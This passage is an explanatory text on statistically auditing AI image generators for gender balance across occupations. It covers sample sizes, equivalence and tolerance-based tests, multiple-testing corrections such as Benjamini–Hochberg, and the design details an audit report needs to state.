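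Showing that a generator is fair takes a large sample. With 400 images, a generator whose true share of women is 50% would pass only about 27% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 860 images. With fewer than about 270, even a sample with exactly 50% women could not pass. Gupta and Brown used 100 images per occupation for each model, which gives a 95% margin of error of 9.8 points for shares near 50%, so their sample is too small to test a 5-point band around that value. These figures assume independent images. If the 400 images came from 20 occupations with a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, they would carry only as much information as about 60 independent images. The interval must also include any uncertainty from correcting the labelling tool's mistakes.

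A 5-point band doesn't suit every occupation. Women make up 4% of US construction workers, so the band would run from 0% to 9%, and a generator that never drew a woman could pass. A band within 20% of the expected share would run from 3.2% to 4.8%, but even a generator whose images matched the 4% exactly couldn't pass with fewer than about 1,600 images.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever says the generator is fair. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, reverse this for formal accusations. They assume the gap is tolerable and certify a violation only if the lower confidence limit for its size exceeds the tolerance. By that standard, 40% in 400 images would be certified as a violation, but 43% would not. For early warnings, they offer a test that misses fewer violations near the edge of the band but raises more false alarms. The auditor has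 to say which kind of claim the test supports, because 46% in 400 images is too little evidence either to certify the generator as fair or to accuse it of a violation.

### Testing many occupations

Running many tests raises the chance of finding a false violation. If a generator were exactly at the edge of the band for 20 occupations, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false violation 64% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value would have to be below 0.0025 to count as a violation.

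Tang and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of reported violations that are false. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*. Every result up to the last one at or below its limit counts as a violation. Suppose five occupations have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are violations. Bonferroni's correction would leave only the first. Tang and colleagues prove their guarantee for groups that don't overlap, so it doesn't cover an audit that tests both "women" and "Black women".

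If a generator must pass on every occupation, the auditor needs no correction for multiple tests, because a generator with even one occupation outside the band has at most about a 5% chance of passing them all. But good generators are likely to fail under this rule. One with an independent 80% chance of passing each of 20 occupations would pass all of them in only about 1% of audits. The auditor should therefore specify how many occupations must pass and choose the number of images with that rule in mind.

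### What the report must state

Huang and Hooker recommend fixing every design choice before looking at the data, collecting the data within a short period, and storing it with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. For an image generator, another auditor needs the following to repeat the test or reject its verdict:

- the product, model version, dates and settings, including safety filters and prompt rewriting
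- the exact prompts, the number of images requested for each, and how many the system refused or the auditor discarded
- the labelling tool, its error rates for each group, every measurement cut-off, and the results at other cut-offs
- the reference distribution, its source and the reason for choosing it
- the tolerance band, the type of test, the correction for multiple tests and the rule for the overall verdict, with proof that the auditor fixed them in advance
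- the counts for each group and prompt, with confidence intervals that allow for related images
- the images, raw scores and individual annotators' answers, or a way to get access to them
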